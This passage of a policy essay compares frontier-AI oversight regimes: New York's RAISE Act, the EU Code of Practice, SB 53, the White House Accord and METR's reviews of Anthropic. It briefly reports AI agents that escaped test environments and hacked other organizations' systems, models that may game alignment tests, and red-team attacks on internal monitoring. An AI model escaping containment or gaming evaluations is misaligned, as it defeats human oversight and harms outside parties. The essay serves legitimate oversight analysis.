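The more important difference may be who runs the RAISE Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that developers will send their reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. It could use that power to ask for more exact descriptions of thresholds and tests without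 waiting for the legislature, or it could do very little.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Safety and Security chapter of its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and find another way to show that they do.

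The Code restricts what a framework can leave out by requiring signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework three months before the Code appeared. Anthropic later dropped nuclear weapons from its voluntary policy and stopped mentioning cyber operations. Neither company can drop these subjects from the work it does under the Code.

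Signatories must also define measurable tiers of risk in terms of a model's capabilities, but each developer still chooses the measure and the level. OpenAI's legal document, which is partly meant to satisfy the Code, uses "meaningful counterfactual assistance" for one of its tiers. If the European Commission's AI Office decided that this wasn't measurable, OpenAI would have to defend the wording to a regulator that could fine it, which a voluntary framework wouldn't require.

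A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable, which is close to a pause commitment. The signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk but has to justify them to the AI Office, which receives the framework and a report on each model with few or no redactions. The public gets summaries at most. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers who can't find anyone qualified.

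| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | The developer | The developer | The developer, for risks that the Code names |
| Whether the company may change it | Yes, with a published justification within 30 days | Yes, much as in California | Yes, with reasons that the AI Office can question |
| What the company must publish | Framework and a report on each new model | Framework and a report on each new model | Summaries where needed |
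| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could face a European fine of up to $600 million. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would cost $200 million, the developer would do better to admit it whenever it thought the chance of the full fine was above one in three. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, which could cost far more.

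### Enforcement so far

No company appears to have paid a fine under any of these laws as of early December 2026. New York's law has not taken effect yet, and the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August.

In an early test of California's SB 53, the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke both the law and the company's own framework. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous, which would also be a reasonable defence in court. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write rules that are easy to satisfy. But if the attorney general brought such a case, a judge, rather than OpenAI, would decide what the framework meant.

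The EU may act first. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organizations' systems. In October, The Next Web, citing Euronews, had reported that the Commission was asking the companies how they contained and tested their models.

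Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover this testing, because it exempts research and development on models that are not yet on the market. If they are right, the law is weakest at the stage when a capability threshold is supposed to matter most. The investigations may also never cover the thresholds themselves, since a company can set a sensible threshold and still build a poor test environment.

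### Anthropic's second framework

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations, separate from its RSP, which it said would remain its voluntary policy. Two months later, it deleted the pause commitment from the RSP. Williams and Freund mention the compliance framework only in a footnote, although it is the document California can enforce most directly.

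Because of this separation, amending the RSP doesn't by itself trigger California's requirement to justify changes, and violating it doesn't by itself break the law. The RSP, the industry's best-known safety framework, is therefore still mostly voluntary. Many people read it closely in February, but it may be the wrong document for finding out what Anthropic is legally required to do.

There is a good argument for having both a voluntary policy, the RSP, and a separate compliance document. If Anthropic could be fined over any sentence in the RSP, its lawyers would want to remove the ambitious ones, and the company would have little reason to promise more than the law required. The voluntary policy can also change faster as the science improves. The compliance document still covers some subjects that the RSP has dropped, such as cyberattacks.

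The separation isn't complete, because California's ban on misleading statements covers what a developer says about catastrophic risk in any document. Anthropic's February Risk Report, for example, rated the risk from known biological weapons as very low while the contractors' filters were off. There is no sign that Anthropic knew they were off, so the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably protect it. A prosecutor might still question whether it was reasonable to publish that rating without checking every route to the models. That possibility may lead the next company that finds such a gap either to check every route before publishing a rating or to say less about risk.

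### What shareholders could sue over

Statements to investors carry a different legal risk. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if its registration statement was materially false or misleading, without having to prove that it meant to deceive them. In 1995, Congress gave companies extra protection for honest forecasts but excluded initial public offerings. This exclusion matters for Anthropic, which told investors in November that it had met its automated-research threshold on the basis of "what we expect from future models". A forecast with specific warnings is still fairly hard to sue over.

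Courts treat vague promises differently from specific ones. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had resigned after violating the company's ethics code. The court considered the code aspirational, so publishing it didn't amount to a claim that everyone at the company obeyed it. An AI company that says it "takes biosecurity seriously" would probably get the same treatment. But if the company says that fewer than 10 percent of novices succeeded with its model, when 14 percent did in its own trial, a shareholder's lawyer can prove the statement false.

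Most findings about thresholds fall between these cases because they are opinions. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the company omits important facts about how the opinion was formed. A survey in which employees changed their answers after a follow-up might be such a fact. Courts have also found that a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. Companies therefore have a reason to update a phrase like "may imminently meet" promptly, as Anthropic did after eight days.

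Securities law, however, protects investors, whose interests can differ from the public's. Shareholders can recover money only if they lost some, usually because the share price fell when the truth came out. If news of faster research pushes the price up, they have little basis for a claim, even if the news alarms everyone else. The threat of lawsuits makes published numbers more reliable, but it may also lead companies to publish fewer of them, because leaving figures out of filings can lower their legal risk.

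### The White House Accord

The newest promises are again voluntary. On 29 September 2026, the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The dates improve on an open-ended pledge because anyone will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor by New Year.

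Under these deadlines, the companies will hire auditors a month before the standards exist. An accountant who audits a bank checks its books against rules the bank didn't write, but until January an AI auditor will have little to check a company against except the company's own framework. The standards also concern internal controls, such as who has to approve a decision, so they may not affect where a company sets its thresholds. A company could pass such an audit with a very lenient threshold if it kept good records of who approved it.

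### What METR could see and publish

Of the outside reviewers whose terms are public, METR has reviewed Anthropic most often, and those terms have changed a good deal. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's early work for Anthropic and OpenAI consisted of informal pilots. The companies gave METR some non-public access and free computing credits. To reliably judge the dangerous abilities of GPT-4 as launched, evaluators would still have had to test the final version and train it further themselves.

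By October 2025 METR was reviewing Anthropic's risk reports and publishing the results. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw drafts with and without redactions, but it couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist of assurances. METR's March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) went further and judged each of Anthropic's five redactions against four criteria, so readers could learn whether the missing passages mattered without learning what was in them.

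Progress wasn't steady. When METR reviewed Anthropic's case on automated research in May, the company's report had no marked redactions to judge, but it relied heavily on unpublished evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that METR did not assess whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. A company can avoid scrutiny of its redactions by summarising evidence instead of blacking it out.

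METR also tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that spring. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's posts about the project. They could also withdraw silently, so a fifth company could have joined, disliked its results and left without readers of the published report knowing.

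METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) openly describes the compromises METR made. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These choices are understandable for a first attempt that depended on the consent of four rival companies, but such comparisons are among the things readers most need from an outside reviewer.

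METR received much more information in the eleven-week study of Anthropic's research speed, which found that progress had roughly doubled. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the list in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). It includes data on training, computing power in each area, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. According to Brinsa, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

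Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the results. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on the missing information. It also published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

| Work | What METR could see | What it couldn't publish or judge |
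|---|---|---|
| Early pilots | Some non-public access | The dangerous abilities of GPT-4 as launched, which needed further tests |
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Full and redacted drafts | Anthropic's answers to its checklist |
| Sabotage review, March 2026 | The full report | The redacted passages, though it judged the redactions |
| Automated-research review, May 2026 | Some of the unpublished evidence | Whether Anthropic should have published it |
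| Research-speed study, November 2026 | Extensive internal data and interviews | Most of the evidence it found most informative |

So METR saw more each time, but the public didn't always. By METR's own account, readers in November had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The redactions are more serious because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts who might read it differently can't see it.

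On 15 October, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (Akinai, 2026), adds that their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk team and that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. This is an improvement on the terms of METR's review of another part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, presumably because the work had begun under older terms, even though it came out five days after the announcement.

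Removing the company's veto matters because a reviewer who fears a veto may soften the text, even if the company never blocks a review. Working inside the company should also help reviewers find problems that a written report leaves out. METR's *Updates* (2026) describes a staff member who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. Someone doing similar work on the biology filters might have found the contractors' route to the unfiltered models.

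METR still has no right to be there, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. Under the terms that Williams and Freund describe, the RSP requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and judges that it has "significantly redacted" the report. METR needs the companies' permission, although it doesn't need their money after raising commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

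### Uncertain science and secret evidence

Companies have two main reasons for wanting to make these decisions themselves. One is that nobody yet knows how to measure the risks well, so a legislature that fixed a threshold today might choose the wrong one. The EU's compute threshold is already becoming more lenient as training methods improve. California tries to address this by having its Department of Technology recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but a yearly review is slow when companies release several models a year.

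The other is confidentiality. Anthropic says some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, argued that the details METR had to leave out could show other laboratories how to go faster. If so, publishing proof that AI research is accelerating could speed it up further. Sharing secrets with reviewers also carries some risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

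In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) accepts that the science is immature but draws the opposite conclusion. Companies don't yet make standardized claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an auditor could verify, and a model may do well on alignment tests because it learned to game them in training. Cotra therefore worries that talk of auditing is premature. Researchers can only develop better standards if they can see the evidence and argue about it. An evaluator who reads secret data may give the public a better verdict, but this doesn't improve the science much. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says in EconoTimes' report that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

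Uncertainty is a good argument for flexible thresholds, but not for letting the company revise them itself. The AI Office or New York's new agency could revise a threshold when the evidence changed, and neither would have a launch date to meet. These regulators may well lack the expertise, since most people who understand these models work for the companies that build them. That is a reason to hire some of those people, or to let regulators use reviewers such as METR.

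Evidence can be kept from competitors without leaving companies in control of it, because regulators can read it confidentially. The EU's AI Office already receives far more than the public does. Companies could also wait a year and then publish the evidence they had redacted, which would by then be much less useful to competitors. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress could subpoena Anthropic, an idea Mowshowitz endorses. The company would then have much less say over what it handed over.
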